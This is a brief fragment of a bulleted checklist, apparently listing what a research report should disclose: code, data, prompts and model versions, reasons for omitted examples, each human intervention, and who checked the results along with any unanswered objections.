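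- the code, data, prompts and model versions, with the reason for leaving out any examples
- every human intervention
- who or what checked the result, and which objections remain unanswered
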